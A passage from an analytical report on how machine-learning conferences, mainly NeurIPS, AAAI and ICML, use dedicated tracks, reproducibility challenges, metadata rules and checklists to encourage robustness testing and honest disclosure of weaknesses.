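Anyone who submits a new dataset must include a file in Croissant, a machine-readable format that describes a dataset's licence, files and fields. In 2026, NeurIPS rejected submissions without review if they clearly failed this requirement, and extended the rule to "Responsible AI" fields, such as known biases, limitations and intended uses. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues argue in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (2026) that this information reduces the risk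 of misuse and misleading conclusions. They provide an online editor for completing the fields, and say that reviewers will see a flag on submissions that lack them.

These fields can alert readers to a possible distribution shift, but they don't measure it. For example, if the makers of an X-ray dataset state that every image came from one hospital, readers learn that a model trained on the data could fail elsewhere, but not how badly.

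### AAAI's tracks on safety and alignment

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs another large annual conference, has organised its special tracks by subject. In 2023 it introduced one on safe and robust AI. The *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* invited research on the robustness of AI systems, on algorithms that can guarantee their own safety, and on algorithms that can check other systems. Its listed topics included robustness to perturbations and distribution shifts, safe control, anomaly detection and mathematical verification.

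The track gave robustness research more visibility but did not lower the requirements for evaluation papers. AAAI expected "fundamental contributions" as well as relevance to messy real-world conditions, and papers went through the regular submission procedure. A new method for making models withstand shifts would fit easily, but researchers who had only measured how badly existing models cope would have to argue that their measurements were fundamental.

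AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI*, for the 2024 conference, kept all the earlier topics and added fairness, transparency and problems of generative AI such as made-up facts and leaks of private information. For 2025, AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* invited work on aligning AI systems' goals and actions with human values. One of its eight topics was robustness and security, and another was evaluation.

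The alignment track had its own review criteria: relevance to alignment, engagement with earlier work, novelty of method or analysis, and quality of evaluation. The novelty criterion helps evaluation researchers because a new analysis can satisfy it without a new method. The relevance criterion may exclude them, because a careful test of how well image classifiers work in fog might be excellent robustness research but have too little to do with human values. AAAI (2025) kept the same topics and criteria for the 2026 conference, which had special tracks on alignment and social impact but none named for robustness.

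A track defined by subject can lose its focus on robustness as interests change. The NeurIPS track is open to robustness tests in any field, but its organisers do not reserve places for them, so almost all the papers accepted in a year could be about new datasets. According to NeurIPS, 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation.

### Do papers in the track disclose more?

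The most striking evidence for the track concerns documentation. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) compared 232 dataset papers in the NeurIPS track from 2021 to 2023 with 4,041 papers in two data journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*. A program built around a language model searched each paper for particular kinds of information.

| Information in the paper | NeurIPS track | Data journals |
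|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalise | 65.1% | 8.1% |
| Social concerns, for data about people | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| Plans for maintaining the data | 53.9% | 0.4% |
| Who collected the data | 2.6% | 3.9% |

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues conclude that NeurIPS's recommendation to follow documentation templates significantly increased disclosure. They may be right, but their comparison can't show it because the two groups differ in too many other ways.

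About 91% of the track papers came with a documentation attachment, which the researchers merged into the paper before searching. The journal papers had only their own text. If the templates led authors to state limits in an attachment, the recommendation had a real effect, but people who read only the paper would not see those limits.

The authors also came from different fields. About 94% of the track papers had tested their data with machine learning, compared with 9% of the journal papers. Someone who publishes museum records of Iberian fish has less reason to warn about models trained on them, so machine-learning researchers might have stated more limitations even without a track. Comparing dataset papers by similar authors before and after 2021, with and without the attachments, could test this.

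Other differences probably matter less. The journal papers go back to 2015, when fewer authors stated limits, but even in 2022 only 12% did. The program also made mistakes, though a manual check of about 1% of the sample found it was right 94.6% of the time about limits and social concerns. A program that always answered "no" would be right about limits in roughly 92% of the journal papers, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Still, errors at that rate probably could not produce a gap of 57 points.

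Two further results give mixed evidence on whether asking authors for information works. *Scientific Data* papers stated limits 12.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for *Data in Brief* papers. *Scientific Data* recommends a "Usage Notes" section, and 61% of its papers that stated limits had relevant passages there. This suggests that giving authors an obvious place for the information helps, although the journals may also attract different authors. However, documentation templates also include a question about who collected the data, and track papers were no better than journal papers at reporting this.

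Even a fully causal result would show an effect on disclosure, not on robustness testing. An author can state that a dataset may not generalise and still not test any model on different data.

### What the metadata rule achieved

Al Attrach and colleagues were able to retrieve a Croissant file for 426 (85.7%) of the 497 papers accepted to the track in 2025. Their breakdown by host gives reason to doubt that this high rate shows authors comply when a conference insists.

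| Where the data were hosted | Papers | With a Croissant file |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 321 | 319 |
| Kaggle | 36 | 36 |
| Dataverse | 11 | 11 |
| DOI or other registry | 34 | 34 |
| GitHub | 19 | 19 |
| Zenodo | 4 | 4 |
| No public dataset link | 72 | 3 |
| Total | 497 | 426 |

For most authors, complying took little more than uploading the data to a popular site. Hugging Face, Kaggle and Dataverse, which automatically generate the core of a Croissant file when someone uploads a dataset, account for 366 of the 426 files (86%). At most 60 papers had authors who needed to produce the file themselves, and probably fewer, because a DOI (a permanent identifier) can lead to a repository that generates one.

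Few of the 71 papers without a file appear to have broken the rule. Sixty-nine of them had no public link to a dataset, often because they presented a method, a software framework or a testing protocol. In reinforcement learning, where researchers often build simulated environments instead of collecting data, only 6 of 16 papers had a file. Of the 425 papers with a public dataset link, 423 had a file, so the rule succeeded if its aim was to make datasets easy to find and load.

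The rule may also have influenced where authors put their data, since NeurIPS recommended the sites that generate files. Measuring that effect would require knowing where similar authors hosted their data before 2025.

A Croissant file can also contain very little. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face, and for five of them the automatically generated Croissant file did not describe the structure of the records. They were promoting their own tool for generating these files and had chosen mostly medical data, which are difficult to describe automatically. Their result therefore doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that counting files overestimates how much a reader can learn from them.

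The Responsible AI fields are a more revealing test because authors have to write the answers. Very few submissions included them in 2025, according to NeurIPS. Authors may have skipped these fields because they take effort, or because they were optional that year while the core file was mandatory. The 2026 rule makes both mandatory, so comparing the two years could help separate these explanations. Even if the completion rate is high, the answers would still need checking, since authors can fill in a "limitations" field without saying anything useful.

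Of the 155 reviewers who answered the 2025 survey, 11% had judged the datasets from the paper alone. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and more conscientious reviewers may have been more likely to do so.

### Quality beyond documentation

Winata and colleagues looked for signs of careful work in 100 accepted and rejected submissions to the NeurIPS track from 2022 to 2024. Experts labelled each paper using DataRubrics, a set of ten dimensions including where the data came from, who annotated it, and how the authors checked its quality. A second expert then reviewed the labels.

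Accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to describe guidelines for data collection. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that NeurIPS's policy raises standards even among papers the conference rejects. The result would fit equally well if reviewers gave little weight to guidelines when deciding what to accept. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its sample of 100 papers is too small to detect a modest difference between accepted and rejected papers.

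Winata and colleagues also used a language model to label papers from other conferences. CVPR, the computer-vision conference, had the lowest share of dataset papers with guidelines and quality checks, and it had no strict policy on datasheets or checklists. This comparison is closer than the one with data journals because all the papers concern machine learning. But image researchers may have different habits, and the comparison does not show whether a new rule would change them.

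Winata and colleagues compared 100 of the experts' annotations with a language model's output and found that 26% of the annotations were still wrong after the second expert's review. In many of these cases, the experts had confused human-written annotations with machine-generated ones. An ordinary reviewer with several papers to read will probably miss more than two experts working from a detailed rubric.

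Publishing more evaluation papers does not guarantee good evaluations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences, including NeurIPS. Keywords and an automatic filter narrowed the initial 46,114 articles, and 29 experts read those that remained. They kept 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

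Only 16.0% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, readers cannot tell from a paper whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would produce. About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 27% relied at least partly on the data that were easiest to obtain. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty for every main score and including reworded versions of the same question.

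Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it is easier to judge whether an article contains a statistical test than to answer most of the other questions, and errors could not plausibly have reduced a majority to 16%.

The review does not separate dedicated tracks from main tracks, so it cannot show whether NeurIPS's track published better or worse benchmarks than other venues. Under NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines, the track's reviewers assess the statistical soundness of papers that propose evaluation methods. For papers that propose benchmarks, the corresponding advice covers task design, choice of questions and set-up, but does not explicitly mention uncertainty. A small addition asking reviewers to consider uncertainty in these papers too would target a weakness that the review found to be very common.

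### Whether method papers change

A successful evaluation track could still leave most of the problem unsolved. Researchers who like evaluation could publish more of it while those proposing new methods kept submitting to the main track with the same limited tests. In the earlier example, authors gained $p\,(a_0 - a_w)$ by hiding a weakness. Here $a_0$ is the chance that the main track accepts a paper that mentions no weakness, and $a_w$ is the chance that it accepts one that admits a weakness. Opening a second track does not directly change either.

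NeurIPS advises researchers to choose a track based on their main contribution. In its example, researchers evaluate language models on legal tasks with new stress tests and assessments by lawyers. They may choose the evaluation track if the evaluation is their main contribution, or the main track if they mainly use it to justify a new model for legal reasoning. Main track reviewers can still demand strong tests, but only as support for the model they are judging.

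A separate track for evaluation papers might even worsen robustness testing in the main track. NeurIPS says the wider scope of its evaluation track makes it a clearer fit for some work that authors previously sent to the main track. If those papers move, main-track reviewers will see fewer examples of good robustness testing, and some may come to regard it as the other track's responsibility. This is speculation, but organisers should consider it before moving evaluation papers out.

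The best reply to the objection is that a published benchmark makes testing easier for everyone. Without one, authors who want to test on shifted data must collect the data, write the code and persuade reviewers that the test is fair. Once a benchmark is published, they can download it instead. As more authors run the test, a paper that doesn't report the results looks more suspicious.

The earlier example shows how large this effect could be. There, half of all authors tested and reported only good news. If that share is $t$ instead, and $a_s$ is again the chance of acceptance for a paper that reports strength, informed reviewers would give a silent paper a chance of

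$$a_0 = \frac{p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-t)\,a_s}{p + (1-p)(1-t)}.$$

With the earlier figures, a convenient benchmark that raises $t$ from 50% to 90% cuts $a_0$ from 25% to about 21%. The advantage of hiding a weakness shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.75 without any conference requirement.

The calculation holds only if reviewers know that the benchmark exists and that most authors have tried it. Reviewers must also draw the right conclusion from an unreported result, which many people in Jin and colleagues' disclosure experiment failed to do. A benchmark that is well known in its subfield might meet these conditions, but an obscure one published among nearly 500 other papers would not.

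A competition can reach the developers of methods more directly. RoCo-Spring, a NeurIPS 2026 competition, tests models that match points between images, using both clean and corrupted images. According to Agnihotri's call, entrants can work on optical flow (how each point moves between video frames), stereo matching (how far away things are, judged from two cameras) or scene flow (how things move in three dimensions). The organisers judge the clean and corrupted results together, so a team that ignores rain and blur risks a worse result.

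In the first section's example, model A leads on the standard test and model B leads on shifted data. If a competition weighted the two tests equally, B would win 85 to 77. A's developers would then have a reason to work on robustness before entering, even if they had no interest in evaluation. RoCo-Spring also takes short workshop papers on failures, metrics and model behaviour, so evaluation researchers can take part in the same event.

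The corrupted images come from the benchmark in *RobustSpring* (Oei, 2026). Robustness on it varied widely with the type of corruption, so a single average could hide a serious weakness. Experiments indicated that results on the benchmark reflect real-world robustness. But entrants can download the images before submitting their predictions, which lets them tune their methods to the corruptions in the test. A good score is therefore weaker evidence about conditions that the organisers did not include. The competition also covers only three related tasks and the teams that choose to enter.

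Researchers could better judge whether dedicated tracks improve method papers by measuring how many main-track papers report results on a robustness benchmark from the track, as a share of those for which the benchmark is suitable. They would need to compare that share before and after the benchmark's publication, ideally alongside a similar subfield that had no new benchmark. Counts of submissions, metadata files and documented limits cannot settle the question. Citations would also be a poor measure, since an author can cite a benchmark without running it.

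## Tracks for re-testing published results

Some conference tracks publish work by outside researchers who re-test published claims. A new benchmark makes future papers easier to test, but doesn't itself check these existing claims. The researchers might rerun the original experiments, repeat them with other data or settings, or show that the results don't support the conclusion. They can publish this work without introducing a new method or benchmark.

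Such a track could also change papers that nobody ever re-tests. Authors who expect someone to check their work have a reason to run tests that might expose a weakness and to report it first. This deterrent works only if authors face a real chance of a re-test and a failed claim has consequences for them.

### How much deterrence it would take

In the earlier example, a paper had a 30% chance of acceptance if its authors hid a weakness ($a_0$) and 20% if they admitted it ($a_w$). Suppose that each accepted paper with a hidden weakness now has a chance $r$ of a later re-test that exposes it, and that exposure costs the authors $L$, measured in publications. Suppose also that authors who admitted the weakness lose nothing. Hiding it is then worth $a_0(1 - rL)$ and admitting it is worth $a_w$, so admitting is better only if

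$$rL > 1 - \frac{a_w}{a_0}.$$

The right-hand side is one third here. If exposure cancels the paper's whole benefit ($L = 1$), re-tests deter only if they expose more than a third of such papers. If they expose one in a hundred, the loss from exposure has to exceed the value of 33 publications. A loss that large might be realistic for fraud, but not for an unflattering accuracy figure. Delay weakens the threat further, since a doctoral student may have found a job long before anyone checks the thesis work.

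The re-test also has to measure the right thing. Rerunning model A from the first section on the standard test would only confirm its 94%. A test on shifted data would expose its weakness, but A's authors could reply that they never claimed anything about such data. The threat of a re-test therefore affects what authors claim more than what they leave out, and some may respond by claiming less or writing more vaguely.

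### The "Refutations and Critiques" proposal

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose such a track in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, published in NeurIPS's track for position papers. They want it at the three largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, probably starting with a pilot.

They rejected the name "Reproducibility" as too narrow, because a result can be reproducible even if its interpretation is wrong. One of their examples is "model collapse", the prediction that generative models will rapidly get worse as they train on text and images made by earlier models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the proposal, showed that the prediction depended on throwing away all the older data at each step. Models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data degraded little or not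 at all. This was robustness evaluation because it showed that the conclusion failed when one condition changed, and it did not require finding a mistake in the original experiments.

The track would take critiques of any influential machine-learning paper, including the critic's own. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive, and about a central claim or method, and how much it matters to the field. Critiques of more influential papers would score higher. Reviewers would reject submissions that only dispute who deserves credit or criticize minor details. Critics might not be able to stay anonymous, since their evidence may include public exchanges with the original authors.

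Reviewers would also check that the original authors know about the objections and have had a fair chance to respond. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest inviting those authors into the review in a special role and letting them publish a reply, as many journals do. They don't say whether the original authors would vote on acceptance. A vote would let people block criticism of their own work, so giving them only a right of reply seems safer.

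Finally, the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, much as a journal attaches a correction. This is probably the plan's most useful deterrent. It raises $L$ without formal punishment, because everyone who looks up the original would see that someone has challenged it.

### Why critics want their own reviewers

Critics of a published paper can already submit to the main track. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues, reviewers often don't care about that paper and so find the critique uninteresting, while a few have ties to the original work and oppose the critique.

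Raff and Farris (2022) described a similar problem in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*. In the first NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, multiple reviewers complained that papers lacked novel algorithms, although the track was explicitly not about algorithms. It had no guidelines for reviewers on what an accepted paper should contain. This is one reviewer's recollection, but some authors made much the same complaint in NeurIPS's survey four years later, when the track was well established.

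Raff and Farris therefore asked for explicit reviewing guidelines and for reproducibility tracks at every conference. The only such track they knew of was at SIGIR, a conference on search technology, and they thought it was too limited because it accepted only papers that revisited earlier techniques. They wanted tracks to also accept research on reproducibility itself, such as user studies and work on incentives. SIGIR's narrow track may be the more useful model for robustness, however, because it was for papers testing whether old methods work on additional problems or under altered conditions.

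They also warned against relying on a paper's original code. Researchers spent years using the code released with word2vec, a well-known method for representing words as lists of numbers. Six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code and the paper describe different steps. Re-running the original code can confirm a reported number but miss an error like this, so a track should also value attempts to rebuild a method from its description.

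### The sample submission

The proposal included an example of what the track might publish. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined a paper by Nguyen and colleagues that had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025 and was chosen for an oral presentation. That paper introduced min-p, a rule for choosing each word as a language model writes. Min-p excludes words that are much less likely than the most likely one. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it produced better and more varied text than existing rules, including top-p, which keeps only the most likely words up to a fixed total probability.

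The critics began with the scores from human judges. The original paper had left out the judges' ratings of a third rule, basic sampling, which were a third of the data. Nguyen and colleagues had also pooled every setting into one statistical test before concluding that min-p did better "across all settings". The critics ran twelve separate tests in the high-diversity setting, which Nguyen and colleagues had told them to focus on. Min-p was significantly better at the 5% level in five tests, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

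The critics then varied the evaluation settings on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They tested nine models, each before and after its final stage of training, at 31 levels of randomness and with three seeds. If a rule had its own setting, they tried six values of it. Min-p did no better than the other rules when each rule got the same number of attempts to find a good combination of settings. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. The critics ran everything again with the standard format, and min-p did better than the other rules on 2 of 12 models. The two rounds took about 6,000 hours on a high-end chip, which most student groups could not afford.

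Unequal tuning may have helped min-p in another of the original experiments, where a language model judged the writing. Min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling.

The critique makes a strong case that min-p is not consistently better. It also concludes that min-p does not improve quality or diversity at all, but the human ratings don't establish that. Five of the twelve tests on those ratings were significant, and chance alone would produce about 0.6 if min-p had no advantage. However, the tests are not independent, because the same people gave all the ratings. The mathematics results support the broader conclusion better, but they provide little evidence about creative writing.

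According to the critics, Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings, withdrawing figures on how many software projects used min-p, and running a new study with human judges. They did not change their conclusions. They could make these changes because the final version of their paper was not yet due. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the big conferences generally have no procedure for attaching a correction after that deadline.

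### Hostile, trivial and mistaken critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the objection that the main track already publishes important refutations. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, won an award for a 2021 paper showing that many supposed advances in reinforcement learning were not improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get through review and often come too late, since Agarwal and colleagues were re-examining papers up to six years old.

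The claim about harder review rests on anecdotes, as the proposal admits, and the main track rejects most papers of every kind. A better argument for the track is the case of a researcher who found that a much-discussed training method had beaten only a badly tuned baseline. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, thinking that a paper on it would earn no credit. A dedicated track would give credit for such papers.

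The track might also attract petty or hostile submissions, or campaigns against researchers known for influential papers. Schaeffer and colleagues rely on their review criteria and the right of reply to prevent this. The criteria should stop most trivial complaints, but they can't stop a laboratory from examining only its competitors' papers, though a hostile rival's criticism can still be correct. The preference for influential papers also has a drawback, because researchers would have little reason to expect a re-test of their ordinary papers.

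Refutations can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues announced that a defense against adversarial inputs was not robust, then found errors in their experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that the track would need rigorous standards and perhaps several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers.

That answer doesn't address the incentive to find fault. Suppose a critic runs ten independent tests of a sound claim, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and the critic can write a paper about it. If all ten tests confirm the claim, the critic may have nothing to publish. The proposal welcomes reproducibility studies, but a confirmation changes few minds and would probably score badly for significance. Critics would then be tempted to report results selectively, like the authors they criticise.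 Reviewers could ask critics to list every test they ran, and the track could accept careful confirmations on equal terms with critiques.

The proposal argues that reforming ordinary peer review won't work because conferences have too few qualified reviewers and a few weeks is too short to find deep flaws. Both problems would also affect the new track, though the proposal does not treat reviewer workload as an objection to it. Critics could take as long as they liked before submitting, but reviewers would still have only weeks to judge a dispute between two groups of experts.

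### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

NeurIPS has since opened a related track in which a journal does the reviewing. It grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau launched at ICLR in 2018. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, an announcement by the organisers, early participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their results. Many were students, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge.

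The organisers then tried to make the work count for more in researchers' careers. They first published the reports in ReScience, a journal for reproductions, and in 2023 moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal that reviews papers all year round. NeurIPS included the reports in its poster sessions in 2022 and 2023. The 2025 edition was a one-day conference at Princeton, with its own talks and posters (MLRC (2025)). In 2026, MLRC became an official NeurIPS track, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment.

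TMLR must first accept the study, either as submitted or with minor revisions. An author or a TMLR editor can then nominate it. The MLRC committee only lightly checks that the paper suits the track, and decides whether it gets a talk or a poster. Leaving the full review to TMLR avoids adding to the conference's reviewing load and gives TMLR's reviewers time for several exchanges with authors. The papers are part of TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS, and authors can present them only at the main site in Sydney, not at the satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris.

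The call covers claims published since 2025 by leading conferences and journals. NeurIPS values a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation, which removes much of the incentive to find fault. The call also invites generalisation studies, which test a published claim on new data, settings or types of model. These studies overlap with robustness evaluation. For example, a group could test model A on shifted data and submit the result even if A's original score of 94% is reproducible.

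MLRC (2026) accepted 16 papers, including the min-p critique, which won an Outstanding Paper Award. The critique had been a sample submission meant to promote a separate track. Two of the original papers, one on a fairness method called FACTER and one on interpreting a type of neural network, each have two separate re-tests among the accepted papers.

| Publications | Number |
|---|---|
| MLRC track, 2026 | 16 |
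| NeurIPS journal track, 2026 | 88 |
| TMLR, all papers in 2025 | 1,432 |
| ICLR, 2026 | 5,355 |
| ICML, 2026 | 6,352 |
| NeurIPS main track, 2026 | 7,896 |

The conference figures come from Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, and the TMLR figure comes from ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025*. The journal track lets authors present journal papers of any kind at the conference, and 64 of its 88 papers came from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). That is four times the number of TMLR papers in the reproducibility track.

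The three conferences published 19,603 papers, or about 1,200 for each of the 16 papers in the MLRC track. One of those 16 audits the code of 100 other papers, but most of the rest re-test a single paper. If $r$ is below one in a thousand, exposure would have to be worse than losing 300 publications to deter the authors in the example. Re-tests are also published elsewhere, and a prize-winning paper is far more likely to be re-tested than an obscure one. Even so, the track is much too small to deter ordinary authors.

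### Cheaper re-tests

AI agents could make re-tests far more common. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face ran a public challenge to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers, about 35% of those at the conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%.

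Hugging Face (2026) avoided the bias towards refutation by giving two points for either fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, and one for a reproduction at toy scale. Participants confirmed several problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness and experiments that were too short to reveal a failure, but some of the supposed falsifications were wrong.

Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A commenter replying to ProCreations, who came second, re-counted the public data and found 405 claims that the judge, a language model, had marked both verified and falsified. One of them was a mathematical statement about a range of values. ProCreations tested the endpoint and found that the statement failed there. Another participant mostly tested values inside the range, dismissed a miss near the endpoint as slow convergence, and received a "verified" verdict.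 The judge had assessed the evidence in each submission without settling which test was better. Such a verdict is a good reason for an expert to look at a paper, but not yet for penalising its authors.

Agents may be more reliable at comparing a paper with its code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues won MLRC's 2026 Best Paper Award for *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, the audit of 100 papers. Their system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of its findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect. Authors can run the same audit before they submit, and would have more reason to if they expected others to run it later.

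Most re-testing in these tracks checks only the claims that papers state. Organisers who want low-effort re-tests to encourage robustness would have to ask participants to change the experiment's conditions as well as repeat it.

### What a failed re-test costs

Making re-tests more likely achieves little if failing one has no consequences. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing whole documents as numbers, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. The case suggests that a paper can be widely cited when the evidence against it is hard to find. It doesn't show whether a prominent refutation would have reduced the citations, and many people may cite Doc2Vec for the idea rather than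 its reported accuracy.

Their other example is a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial inputs. It appeared in Distill, a respected but less prominent journal, and has 2% as many citations as the original. Most responses to a famous paper probably get far fewer citations than the paper, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether researchers changed their minds.

A more informative study would compare citations over time for re-tested papers and similar papers with the same early citation record, separating citations that rely on the claim from those that dispute it. The ICML challenge created a large group to study. Researchers could also check whether authors whose claims failed include more robustness tests in their next papers, which matters more here than citations do.

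Abid reports that several authors contacted after the ICML challenge confirmed the findings and began corrections, as Nguyen and colleagues partly did for min-p. But NeurIPS's call for reproducibility papers does not provide for linking a re-test to the original paper, so readers who download the original may never find out that its main claim failed.

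## Requiring robustness tests of every paper

Re-tests cover few papers, and only after publication, whereas a venue's submission rules apply to every paper before reviewers decide. In the first section's example, model A scored 94% on the standard test and 60% on shifted data, and its authors could publish the 94% and leave out the 60%. Whether a submission rule would get the 60% reported depends on how strong the rule is.

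| What the venue requires | Main cost | What A's authors would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a question, with "no" allowed | Minutes | Admit that the paper has no test on shifted data |
| A written statement | An hour or so | Describe where A might fail |
| A standard table or card | An hour or so, plus agreeing on the format | Fill in the entry for shifted data or leave it visibly blank |
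| An experiment | Computing time and labour | Report a score on shifted data |
| An experiment that someone checks | The same, plus the checker's time | Report the correct score |

The wording of a question matters as much as its place on this scale. Authors who hid the 60% result can truthfully answer "no" if the venue asks whether the paper reports a test on shifted data, but not if it asks whether they ran one.

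Written statements can be vague. For example, "Our method may not generalise to all settings" is true of every method. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more useful form, which names the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the standard it must meet. A statement in this form might say that A keeps at least 85% accuracy on images with a stated amount of random noise. Readers could check that claim and would notice that it doesn't cover other conditions, such as fog.

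A venue that requires a robustness test also has to specify the distribution shift. If researchers can choose the shift themselves, they will probably choose one that their method handles well.

A venue can require papers to report a robustness score without requiring a good one. Li and colleagues predicted, and then confirmed, that existing methods for making image models resist attack are unlikely to be very robust on shifted data. A venue that set a high pass mark could therefore reject most papers in that field, including those that make progress, while asking only for the score would avoid this.

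### The NeurIPS question about error bars

NeurIPS's checklist is among the weaker requirements. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit it, but accepts almost any honest answer. The 2026 version has 16 items, does not count towards the page limit and appears with the published paper. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a sentence or two of explanation.

In item 7, NeurIPS asks whether the paper reports "suitably and correctly defined" error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should say what varied between measurements, such as the random starting point of training or the split between training and test data. They should also explain how they calculated the bars, what they assumed,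 and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

This is good advice, but authors can follow it without training a second model. If A got 94% of 10,000 test images right, the standard error from the choice of images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0024,$$

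or about a quarter of a percentage point. A's authors can report this after one training run and answer "yes". Another run with a different seed might score 91%, and nothing in the calculation would warn readers of that. The request to say what varied is therefore the most useful part of the guidance.

Authors may also answer "no" if they justify it. NeurIPS gives the example that error bars would be "too computationally expensive", and adds that "no" and "n/a" are generally not grounds for rejection. The meaning of "n/a" is unclear because the general instructions allow it when information is unavailable, while the guidance for item 7 reserves it for papers without experiments.

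The NeurIPS checklist is stricter about reproducibility than about error bars. In the template, which appears at the end of *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026), NeurIPS warns that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" for reproducibility if the paper has experiments, but it gives no such warning about error bars. Zhou and colleagues answered "yes" to item 7, on error bars, and explained that the paper reports error bars or standard deviations "where appropriate". Readers have to search the paper to learn what those bars measure.

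### Shifted data and attacks

None of the 16 items is about whether authors tested their method on shifted data or adversarial inputs. The first two come closest. Under "Claims", authors confirm that their claims match how far they expect the results to generalise. Under "Limitations", NeurIPS advises them to consider how robust their results are when assumptions fail, and whether they used only a few datasets or runs. Its example is a face-recognition system that struggles in low light, which is a distribution shift. But authors can satisfy the item by discussing the problem without measuring it.

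NeurIPS also promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. In the earlier model of authors' incentives, this is meant to raise $a_w$, the chance that a paper is accepted if it admits a weakness.

Readers could learn a little about missing tests from two other items. In item 9, authors confirm that they followed the NeurIPS code of ethics, which includes assessing and communicating how well their datasets represent the intended population. That is close to a rule about distribution shift, but readers can't learn from a "yes" what the authors found. In item 8, on computing resources, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose if the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed ones. Readers might learn that the authors ran 500 hours of unreported experiments, but not whether any tested robustness.

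The checklist's origins probably explain the gap. According to NeurIPS (2021), its designers drew on an earlier reproducibility checklist, on standard forms for documenting datasets and models, and on other organisations' ethics guidance. They wanted to improve reproducibility, transparency and ethics, but did not treat robustness as a separate aim.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences in language research, largely based its checklist on the 2021 NeurIPS one. Its question about error bars is better in one respect, because it also covers whether readers can tell if a number is an average, the best of several runs or a single run. A would have to make clear that its model was trained once. The checklist has no question about testing on shifted data or under attack, although the guidance on limitations repeats NeurIPS's advice about failed assumptions.

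ACL Rolling Review also accepts a justified "no", but it rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to give either a relevant section or a justification. It can also do so if answers are misleading. The completed checklists of accepted papers appear as appendices under the policy in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), so readers as well as reviewers can see which questions the authors answered "no".

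NeurIPS has stronger rules for other matters. It requires the final version of every accepted paper to disclose funding and competing interests from the previous 36 months. It could similarly require authors to state the conditions under which they tested their method. Its requirement for new datasets is stricter still, since they need a metadata file in a standard form, but this file describes data and does not report tests.

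No machine-learning conference appears to require robustness experiments from every paper, though a small or specialised venue may do so. The nearest case is GenBench (2024), a workshop task that asked participants to rework one of three popular language-model benchmarks so that it differed more from a model's training data. It also asked them to explain how they measured the shift, report some models' results and include a card classifying the test. However, the organisers said that they had "no strict requirements" beyond the paper's format. The shifted test was also the participants' whole contribution, so the task shows little about how researchers would react to a robustness requirement for ordinary method papers.

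### Proposals for stronger rules

Oh's proposal is the least demanding, with no pass mark and no new experiments. Submission checklists would prompt authors to describe how robust their conclusions are, and reviewers would ask whether the wording of a claim matches the evidence. If a model ranked first on average but performed best on only one dataset in ten, its authors would have to say so or stop implying that it was consistently better.

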